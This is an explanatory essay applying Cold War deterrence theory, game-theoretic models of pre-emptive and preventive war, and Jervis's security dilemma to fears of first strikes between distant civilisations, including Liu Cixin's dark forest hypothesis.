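# Nuclear deterrence and the security dilemma as precedents for first-strike fears between civilisations that cannot communicate

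## What does it mean to fear a first strike from strangers who cannot be reached?

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or cripple an opponent before it attacks. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a nuclear first strike by the other and designed its forces with that threat in mind. Political scientists and economists developed theories of how two such rivals can end up in a war that neither wanted. Astronomers, philosophers and novelists have since applied some of those ideas to two civilisations around different stars, too far apart to communicate usefully or check each other's intentions. Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilisation, so every claim about how one would behave is an inference from theory or from human history.

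### The terms of nuclear strategy

The plainest example of a first strike is a salvo of missiles aimed at every bomber base, missile silo and command post the other side has, so that it has little left to fire back. A government might order one for either of two reasons. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the other side is about to attack, as when satellite pictures show a rival fuelling its missiles and a government launches within the hour to catch them on the ground. A preventive attack is made because the other side may become more dangerous later, whether or not an attack seems near. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) gives an example from 1954, when a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring on a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland.

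The case for preventive war rests on arithmetic. If every year carries the same chance of war, war becomes certain in the long run. At one per cent a year, it is more likely than not within seventy years. Weapons also grow more destructive, so a war fought soon would do less damage than one fought later. Korhonen calls this logic mathematically sound, but it fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough. If the chance starts at ten per cent and halves every year, the total chance of war over all future time is less than nineteen per cent. The argument for striking now therefore depends on a political assumption that relations will not improve enough to matter.

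Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. Korhonen cites one analysis of the United States and Russia in which the ability to destroy any ten cities in retaliation counted as an adequate deterrent. The threat works only if a country can still retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which is called a second-strike capability. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker cannot find them to destroy them. A country that keeps all its bombs on one airfield has little deterrent, because a single strike could destroy them all, and in a crisis an enemy would be strongly tempted to attack first.

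### How to read a payoff table

Game theorists represent such situations as tables. In this one, which uses invented numbers, two sides, A and B, each choose between waiting and striking.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both wait, either side would lower its payoff from 10 to 8 by striking. If both strike, either side would lower its payoff from 3 to 0 by waiting. Both cells are therefore equilibria, although both sides prefer the peaceful one (game theorists call this a stag hunt). The other two cells are not equilibria, because the side that waited could raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by striking.

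The table is based on the assumption that A knows what B wants. A player's type is its character, such as hostile or peaceful, which others can only estimate. In *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, for instance, some civilisations want two-way communication and others are belligerent. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) divides civilisations into those that seek survival and those that value destroying others' capacity to act, and each civilisation alone knows its own type.

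A's best choice depends on B's type. Suppose a hostile B always strikes, a peaceful B always waits, and A thinks B is hostile with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *p*) to A on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 0.4. If *p* is 0.41, an A that wants peace attacks, even though B may well want peace too. B must also estimate the chance that A is hostile or merely frightened. Much of what rival governments on Earth do, such as talking, spying, signing treaties and sending inspectors, amounts to an effort to change *p*.

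### What distance does to knowledge

Light delay is the time light takes to travel between two parties, and no signal or weapon can make the trip faster. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a question sent there could be answered in about eight and a half years. Most conceivable partners are much farther away. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message towards the star cluster M13, and no reply could arrive for roughly 50,000 years.

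Delay also makes information out of date. Astronomers who found a civilisation fifty light years away would see it as it was fifty years ago. A weapon launched at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 500 years to get there, so it would reach a society 550 years older than the one the astronomers saw. About 550 years have passed since William Caxton set up the first printing press in England. Nobody could say what the society would be able to do by then. The two civilisations could also start much further apart in age. Korhonen cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth.

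A stranger's aims are hardly easier to know. Korhonen expects alien thinking to be very hard to understand, so a civilisation could never be sure whether another was planning an attack. Lane thinks the ignorance is less complete, and argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an advanced civilisation, whatever its final goals, would share with other intelligent agents the intermediate goals of preserving itself and acquiring resources. This may well be right, but it is little help in predicting an attack, because a wish to survive is a reason both to destroy a dangerous neighbour and to avoid provoking one.

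The two sides may also have no shared language in which to reassure each other. Senders of interstellar messages usually hope that mathematics and chemistry will serve as common ground. In *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, Andrews describes how the Arecibo message began with a numbering system and went on to chemical formulas, Earth's population and a human figure. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubt that such messages could carry much meaning. They rely on a theory in the philosophy of language that an utterance gets its meaning from its use in a context. People can learn a wholly unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do as they speak, and an exchange of signals across light years allows neither. Someone who rejects that theory can resist the conclusion, but a promise not to attack would still seem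 much harder to convey than a number.

### Four losses

People often sum this up by saying that the two civilisations "cannot communicate", which conflates four losses that can occur separately and call for different remedies.

Without conversation, neither side can ask a question, hear the answer and ask again in time for it to be useful. A human colony fifty light years from Earth would have this problem even though it still spoke a human language, because correcting each misunderstanding would take a century. Korhonen points out that the logic of interstellar fear applies to colonies and home worlds as much as to alien species.

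Without a shared language, two civilisations can receive each other's messages but cannot read them. Two ships' crews who meet on a beach have the same problem at first, but they can point at things and learn each other's words. Civilisations light years apart cannot learn this way because each exchange takes years.

Without inspection, neither side can check what the other says about its weapons or intentions, even with perfect translation. A promise of peace is cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send and that nobody can verify, and a hostile sender would make the same promise. In the prologue to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2015), a human tells aliens the story of a wolf that dresses as a grandmother so that the children will open the door. The aliens can see one another's thoughts, so talking lets them check each other's intentions, and they cannot understand why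 the wolf would speak to its victims and reveal its plan.

Political scientists call the loss of enforceable agreement a commitment problem, meaning that no one can make a binding promise not to use future power. A civilisation might be peaceful, and even let others verify that it is, but still be unable to bind its descendants. This loss is the least peculiar to space, because states on Earth have much the same problem. No world government holds them to their treaties, though they can at least watch for cheating and respond within days.

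*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of Liu's argument, concludes that any one of three conditions might be enough to keep the peace: verifiable intentions, enforceable contracts, or quick, frequent contact. It does not include a shared language. If that omission is right, designing readable messages addresses only a small part of the danger, because a reader who understood every word would still have no reason to believe the message. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis give language a larger role, arguing that a failure to communicate may lead frightened players to destroy each other.

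### From the Great Silence to the dark forest

These fears entered astronomy through the Fermi paradox, which goes back to a lunchtime remark by the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1950. The paradox is the conflict between the ample time technological civilisations have had to spread through the galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. The universe is 13.8 billion years old and the solar system only 4.6 billion, so other civilisations could have had a very long head start.

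The astronomer and novelist David Brin surveyed explanations for why we see no other civilisations. In *The Great Silence* (1983), he reasoned that if travel between stars is possible even at modest speeds, spacefaring species or their machines ought to be everywhere. One explanation for their absence is that something kills them. In *Xenology*, Brin credits the idea of "deadly probes" to science fiction. In Fred Saberhagen's stories, the killing machines, called Berserkers, might be one civilisation's accident. In Gregory Benford's variant, a paranoid species deliberately sends out self-replicating probes that home in on new radio traffic and bomb its source. The scenario requires very few hostile species. A lecturer summarising *The Great Silence* supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic, and adds that others might then be careful about leaking radio waves.

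*Where to Search For Life* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek paper on science fiction as a source of predictions, lists fiction by Leinster (1945), Renmore (1976) and Bear (1987) as forerunners of the dark forest image. In Murray Leinster's story "First Contact", two ships meet in deep space, and neither crew dares go home because the other might follow. The crews can talk, and they end the standoff by swapping ships, which they can do only because they have met face to face.

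Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995) added a weapon. The review *'The Killing Star' by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski* (2024) highlights the book's projectiles, which travel so close to the speed of light that nobody can stop them or be sure where they are. A projectile launched from ten light years away at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive about 37 days after the light of its launch, so a defender might have at most about a month's warning, and only if it happened to be looking at the right spot. By Korhonen's figures, each tonne would carry about 131 gigatons of energy, some twenty times the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

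In the prologue of Liu's *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel of a trilogy, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests to Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist, that he start a science of "cosmic sociology". Distance, she says, hides the inner complexity of civilisations, so a theorist can treat them as points and reason from axioms, as in geometry. She gives him two axioms: "Survival is the primary need of civilization", and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She adds that he will need two further concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them.

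Liu uses the term "chain of suspicion" for a civilisation's doubts about another's intentions, about what the other thinks of its own intentions, and so on. Zhang (2024) explains in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* that civilisation A cannot tell whether B is benevolent or malicious, whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B believes A thinks of B. Whitman Cobb (2021) stresses in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* that distance leaves no way to allay these fears, so even two benevolent civilisations continue to fear each other.

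Commentators interpret the technological explosion in two ways. Whitman Cobb describes it as a civilisation's capacity for rapid technological change under an immediate threat, which would make a weak neighbour most dangerous once someone has alarmed it. *Dark Forest Theory* describes growth that needs no trigger and may exponentially increase a civilisation's power in far less time than one exchange of messages takes. On this broader reading, a weak neighbour would be dangerous even if everyone left it alone.

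Luo Ji eventually reasons that any two civilisations able to communicate can also threaten each other, that neither can learn the other's purposes, and that the weaker may soon become the stronger. He concludes that the universe is a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter, moving silently and shooting whatever it finds. He tests the theory by broadcasting the position of an unremarkable star, and someone destroys the star. He then holds off the Trisolarans, the aliens invading Earth, by threatening to broadcast the position of their world. This deterrence works partly because the two sides can talk. The Trisolarans have planted particle-sized computers on Earth that, as Whitman Cobb explains, keep in touch with their home world in real time. The relationship the novel follows most closely therefore lacks the communication delay that is supposed to make the universe a dark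 forest.

Liu's claim is stronger than Brin's. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (Smith, 2024) contrasts earlier writers, who held that it is rational to hide from a possible killer, with Liu's characters, who hold that it is rational to become one. Brin's scenario needs only one murderous species, while Liu's needs nearly every species to reason alike. Zhang notes that this is close to neorealism, a school of international relations theory that explains what states do by the system they live in rather than by their internal character. Later work has modelled the argument formally, including Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, and *Dark Forest Theory* gives counterexamples showing that the two axioms alone do not yield the conclusion.

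The argument is difficult partly because it combines two motives for attack. Fear of a technological explosion is a motive for preventive attack. It depends on what the other side may become, and it would hold even if the other side had never noticed anyone. The chain of suspicion is a motive for pre-emptive attack, and it starts only if the other side has found its neighbour or soon will, since nobody can shoot at a target they have not located. Evidence against one motive does not refute the other. Proof that technology levels off, for example, would weaken the preventive case but would not reassure two civilisations that had already seen each other and were each wondering whether the other was about to fire. The economist Thomas Schelling described this predicament during the Cold War, with Washington and Moscow in mind, and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

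## Why might two sides that both prefer peace attack each other?

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. Schelling wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military, and later made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. This reasoning ends, in Schelling's words, with "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Whoever fires first has the advantage, so each man's fear gives the other a reason to fire.

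### Does fear multiply by itself?

Schelling rejected the obvious way to calculate the danger, which is to list the chances one by one: that the burglar simply wants to shoot, that he thinks the householder wants to, that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. His reason was that nothing connects one chance to the next. Each has to be guessed separately, and a frightened man can make only a limited number of guesses.

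Schelling's own model assigns each side a single probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and both sides know both probabilities. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5.

Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through irrationality or accident even if it chooses to hold back. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker. If both choose to hold back, the chance of peace is 0.8 × 0.8, and the accidents that favour one side cancel those that favour the other, so holding back is worth 0.64. Attacking a side that has chosen to hold back achieves surprise 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and both sides hold back. If the chance is 80 per cent for each side, holding back is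 worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 per cent. Below that, the only risk of war is the original risk of irrationality or accident, and above it war is certain. One unreliable side is enough to cause a war. If the chance is 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, A attacks to protect itself, and B foresees this and attacks too.

Fear does not escalate here because each side can work out the other's reasoning. If a 20 per cent risk is too small to make the burglar shoot in self-defence, the householder need not fear being shot for that reason, and the burglar knows this. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides moved in turn, with each turn representing another round of "he thinks I think". The result depends heavily on both sides knowing both numbers, but two civilisations that had just detected each other would each have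 to guess the other's.

The spiral returns if fear makes people more likely to shoot by accident. A frightened householder's finger is more likely to slip, and if the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself, each becomes more likely to fire. Warning systems can have the same effect even on governments that stay calm. A radar crew that needs little evidence to report an attack will rarely miss a bomber, but it will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more afraid of surprise has reason to accept more false alarms, and any of them could lead it to retaliate against an attack that never happened. Its rival then has more to fear and makes its own alarms more sensitive.

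Both sides would usually be safer with less sensitive alarms, but an agreement to make them less sensitive is hard to enforce. Sensitivity depends partly on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see. Schelling suggested that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve its opponent's warning system. Perfect knowledge of each other's intentions would not remove the danger, because a false alarm can lead to an attack that neither side intended.

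### A stag hunt in numbers

Without the accidents, Schelling's game is a stag hunt, in which each side would wait if it were sure the other would. The next example is another stag hunt, also with invented payoffs.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Waiting together and striking together are again both equilibria. If both sides are waiting, a side that strikes alone drops from 4 to 3, and if both are striking, a side that waits alone drops from 2 to 0.

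If A thinks B will strike with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*) to A, and striking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Striking is better once *q* is above one third. If A has no idea what B will do and so gives each choice an even chance, waiting is worth 2 and striking 2.5. Striking is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that it does better against an even chance of either choice by the other side, even though peace is the best outcome for both. Dam notes that war is also risk-dominant in the Cold War game that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis apply to first contact. Writers on extraterrestrial contact call this sort of pre-emptive conflict a Hobbesian trap.

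Striking a neighbour that would have waited lowers a side's score by 1 (from 4 to 3), and waiting when the neighbour strikes lowers it by 2 (from 2 to 0), so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If waiting for an attacker meant extinction, scored at −10 instead of 0, the second difference would grow to 12 and the threshold would fall to one in thirteen. But if striking back offered no protection, because two salvos that crossed in space would destroy both civilisations, then both striking would also score −10. The second difference would be zero, and fear of an attack would give no reason to launch one. So the danger depends less on how terrible an attack would be than on whether a side could save itself by striking first or at the same time.

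Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that real governments get stuck in a stag hunt, which "would seem easily resolved by communication". Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes the related objection that the existence of a bad equilibrium is a weak explanation for war unless there is some reason to expect the players to end up in it. Both objections are good when each side knows what the other wants, but much weaker when the payoffs are secret.

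### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that must decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows how strong its own financial, political and moral reasons against arming are, but not how strong the other's are. Nearly all possible governments would prefer that neither side arm. A few have such weak reasons against arming that they would arm whatever the other did.

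Suppose, using invented numbers, that arming against an unarmed rival brings an advantage worth 0.5, that staying unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 12, and that a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Only the five per cent of possible governments with costs below 0.5 would arm even if they were sure their rival would not. But a five per cent chance of facing one of them makes arming worthwhile for any government whose cost is below about 1.1, or nearly eleven per cent of possible governments. An eleven per cent chance of facing an armed rival makes arming worthwhile for any government whose cost is below about 1.7, or seventeen per cent of them. After nine rounds of this reasoning, every possible government arms. An arms race is therefore certain even if both governments prefer mutual restraint and each is 95 per cent sure that the other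 does too.

The reasoning spreads only if enough governments at each step pass it on. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it reaches everyone if the following holds for every possible cost *c*: the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, is at least *c*. If the other 95 per cent of governments in the example all had costs above 6, the reasoning would stop at once, because a five per cent risk does not justify a cost of 6. Likewise, it does not spread in a world with only hostile and peaceful types, as long as the hostile ones are rare enough.

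This contagion also requires secrecy on both sides, and could not occur if even one side's preferences were public. Full knowledge of intentions would therefore remove this cause of war, and Baliga and Sjöström show that much less may be enough.

Their remedy is cheap talk, which at first looks useless because even a government that plans to arm has reason to promise peace. But governments differ in how much they want to avoid guessing wrong about their rival. Suppose each one announces either "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, governments behave as follows:

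- Very tough governments, which have the lowest costs of arming, say "Dove" because they want an unarmed rival, and then they arm.
- Normal governments, which have high costs, say "Dove" and mean it. They stay unarmed if the rival says "Dove" too.
- Fairly tough governments, which fall in between, say "Hawk". They want above all to match whatever the rival does, and this announcement tells them what that will be. Two Hawks both stay unarmed, while a Hawk and a Dove both arm.

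The announcements work because they separate the fairly tough governments from the other Doves. Fear had spread from the very tough governments to the normal ones through this fairly tough group. A normal government that hears "Dove" may still be dealing with a liar, but it no longer has to worry about a rival that would arm out of fear of liars. If committed aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

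Some Doves lie. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's but did not intend to respect the treaty. The scheme can work despite a few such liars and without verification, which makes it unusually relevant to strangers who cannot inspect each other. But both sides have to understand the two messages in the same way and exchange them before either acts. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone ignores the messages, so strangers would have to arrive at the same convention without having agreed on it. Cheap talk also does not help if the danger comes from a faulty warning system, or if striking first is advantageous even against a peaceful rival.

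### When more weapons deter and when they provoke

A very small doubt can be enough to make risk dominance matter. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, working paper 2008, journal version 2010) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last provided it is worth more than a surprise attack on a peaceful neighbour. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the temptation to make such an attack the predatory motive.

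They then gave each group a slightly inaccurate reading of the value of peace. A group attacks when its reading falls below some cut-off. If its reading is very close to the cut-off, it cannot tell whether the other group's reading is above or below, so it has to consider the risk of waiting while the other attacks. The pre-emptive motive is the loss it would avoid by attacking at the same time as the other group instead of waiting. For two equally strong groups, peace now lasts only if its advantage over a surprise attack is greater than the pre-emptive motive, however small the errors become. This condition is the same as peace being risk-dominant. In the stag hunt above, the advantage of peace is 4 − 3 = 1 and the pre-emptive motive is 2 − 0 = 2, so peace fails.

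More weapons make war worse for everyone, but not equally so. In this illustration, with invented numbers, lasting peace is always worth 4.

| Arsenals on both sides | Payoff from striking first | Payoff if both strike | Payoff from waiting while the other strikes | Advantage of peace over striking first | Saving from striking an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
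| Medium | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Very large | −9 | −10 | −11 | 13 | 1 |

If both sides knew exactly what peace was worth, it could last with all three arsenals, and each increase in weapons would make it more secure. If they are slightly uncertain of its value, peace fails with the medium arsenals. The added weapons do little more harm to an attacker but much more to a victim, so waiting becomes much more dangerous. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could be why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent a direct Cold War clash while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They offer these cases as illustrations and do not test the model on them.

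The reassuring result for very large arsenals assumes that once weapons are destructive enough, it hardly matters who fires first. That is plausible for two countries with missile submarines. It would be wrong for a weapon that could wipe out a civilisation before it could retaliate, because firing first would still be an advantage however destructive the weapon was.

Unequal strength can make peace easier to keep, because the stronger side has little to fear from waiting and the weaker side would gain little by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons that an unprovoked attack on it would do the attacker more harm than good. A young civilisation that faced a far more advanced one might therefore have little reason to fear a pre-emptive attack. Its safety would depend on whether the more advanced one had anything to gain from attacking it, now or later.

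Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects its opponent to be aggressive has more reason to hold back. The advantage of moving first depends on whether weapons favour attack or defence, a question that the political scientist Robert Jervis put at the centre of the security dilemma.

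### Wars that full knowledge would not prevent

Knowing the other side's intentions does not help if those intentions will change, or if keeping its word would be too dangerous for the other side. Fearon asked why states ever go to war, since war destroys lives and property and both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it might produce. One of his two main explanations is that governments have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to lie about it. The other is that states cannot always commit to keeping an agreement. This commitment problem can cause a war even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly.

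In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. People often keep promises because a cheated partner can punish them later, but repeated meetings do not help here because the cheated gunslinger would be dead.

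Powell worked out how large the advantage of attacking first has to be to cause a war. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would destroy a tenth of its value. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, it is worth 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, to either state. No division of the territory can give both states 0.54, so at least one will always want to attack. If attacking first raised the chance only to 55 per cent, it would be worth 0.495, which is less than the 0.5 each state would get from an equal split, so that split would keep both at peace.

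Large advantages of this kind may be rare. Fearon points out that even in July 1914, European leaders, who had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, did not reason that someone was bound to attack whatever diplomats agreed. After all, they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually does harm by leaving fewer settlements both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to resolve.

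Preventive war comes from the same inability to make a binding promise, but here the temptation to break the promise comes later. Suppose A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and will soon have a 60 per cent chance. A war would again destroy a tenth of the territory's value. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, of the territory's original value. If B waits, A will be able to demand what it could then win by fighting, which is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, leaving B with 0.46. A would promise today to settle for less later, because it does not want a war while it is weak, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Even if A handed B the whole territory until then, B would still do better by attacking now unless that period accounted for at least nearly a third of everything at stake.

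Whether B attacks depends on how fast power is shifting. If A's chance of winning were to rise only from 30 to 35 per cent, B would keep 0.685 by waiting, more than the 0.63 it could expect from fighting. Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power must exceed what fighting would destroy, which is 0.1 here. A's expected gain from a war rises by 0.27 in the first case, but by only 0.045 in the second. The condition also covers surprise attacks, because a state that decides not to strike gives its opponent the chance to do so, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

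Learning more about the other side can even make this kind of war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. In Powell's account, war came after they had become more certain about him. Days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Preventive motives may also be common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

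Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side obliterates the other. Most wars on Earth end with both states still in existence and still unable to make binding promises. This gap in the theory matters less in space, because the hunters in Liu's dark forest intend obliteration.

Liu's technological explosion is the extreme case of a shift in power. When a neighbour has no chance of winning a war today but is certain to win one later, attacking it now is worthwhile by Powell's condition if the war would destroy less than half of what is at stake. That would rule out many wars over territory, where the attacker wants the land intact, but few attacks by a civilisation that wanted only to be rid of its neighbour and expected no retaliation, since it would not count the ruin of the neighbour's planet as a loss.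 Peace in Powell's model also depends on each side being able to offer the other a share of the prize, and civilisations light years apart might have nothing to hand over. A rising civilisation could then be unable to appease a frightened one, even where a bargain would leave both better off.

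## What is the security dilemma, and when is it severe?

A security dilemma arises when the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Before the First World War, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade. Such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judged Grey half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

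Householders seldom have this problem, because bars on a window alarm nobody except burglars. Governments often have no equivalent of window bars to buy.

### From Herz and Butterfield to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group that lives alongside others with no authority above them fears attack, so it acquires power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to fear. Herz thought this had happened throughout history wherever groups lived without a common government, and that the nuclear standoff was only its most extreme form.

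The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same trap in 1951 but attributed it to psychology. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Butterfield's "irreducible dilemma" was that leaders cannot enter into the fears of their rivals. Leaders know that they mean no harm and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. If Butterfield was right, rivals would be safer if they could better imagine each other's fears. Herz's version is harder to escape, because the commitment problem would remain even if rivals understood each other perfectly.

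Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what a rival's weapons are for, then choose whether to deter or reassure that rival. British leaders in the mid-1930s risked inflaming German nationalism if they confronted Nazi Germany, and risked letting it get ahead in an arms race if they accepted its rearmament.

Given all this, Jervis asked why "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are harder to kill than people. When a friend feared that war would ruin England, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive being cheated or attacked does not have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could watch upheavals on the Continent until an aggressor showed itself. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could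 not wait that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. A civilisation confined to one planet and facing a weapon that could sterilise it would be more like a person than a state, because a single attack could kill it.

### What makes the dilemma better or worse

Jervis's theory has two main variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether outsiders can tell a force built for defence from one built for attack.

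The balance affects arms races by changing how much each side must spend to offset its rival's spending. Suppose offsetting each dollar a rival adds takes 50 cents. If A spends an extra $100 million, B responds with $50 million, A with $25 million, and so on, so total extra spending never exceeds $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, each response is larger than the last, and the tenth increase, counting A's first, is more than $3.8 billion.

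In a crisis, neither side has time to acquire more weapons, so the severity of the dilemma depends on whether striking first with existing forces is better than absorbing an attack. When it is, each government may fear that the other will strike out of the same fear, even if both would prefer to wait. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Geography and technology largely determine whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defenders gain from anything that slows attackers or exposes them on the way, such as a mountain range or an ocean. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan because it had few roads and no railways on which Russia could bring up its larger army. Governments can also create barriers by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands.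 Japan could then defend its home waters but could not defeat the American fleet far from them.

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs have often been wrong. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded Europeans that attack was stronger, so in 1914 each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence the advantage. Jervis writes that if the two sides had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Britain and France then expected the next war to favour the defence too, but in 1940 German tanks broke through the French lines.

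The second variable matters because a peaceful state that can buy purely defensive arms does not have to frighten anyone. Its neighbours can tell from what it buys that it is peaceful, and they get a warning if it starts buying other kinds of arms. Forts are the clearest example because they cannot advance into another country, though even they can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. Anti-aircraft missiles also look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

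Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to destroy the other's in retaliation. A system that shielded cities would have threatened this arrangement, because its owner could have attacked without fearing retaliation. Missiles aimed at cities could be defensive, because their only sensible use was to retaliate.

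### The four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. The nuclear postures in this table are his examples.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A milder dilemma: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
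| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines that the other side can find and sink | Doubly stable: missile submarines that nobody can find |

In the doubly dangerous world, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to it, and that land-based missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads could bring it back. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left. If every missile carries ten, an attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 200 missiles and keep the other 800. Such a missile is as useful for a first strike as for retaliation, so its owner cannot prove which it is for.

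Recognising such a danger can make it worse. Both superpowers had vulnerable bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and Jervis argues that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood the risk this created, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

Jervis found the milder dilemma in most periods of history. A fortified country usually also has an army that could invade its neighbour, so its intentions remain unclear. But the neighbour can stay safe with a smaller force, and keeping that force small shows that it has no plans to attack. Single-warhead missiles in strong silos have a similar effect. Either side could use them to attack, but an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed.

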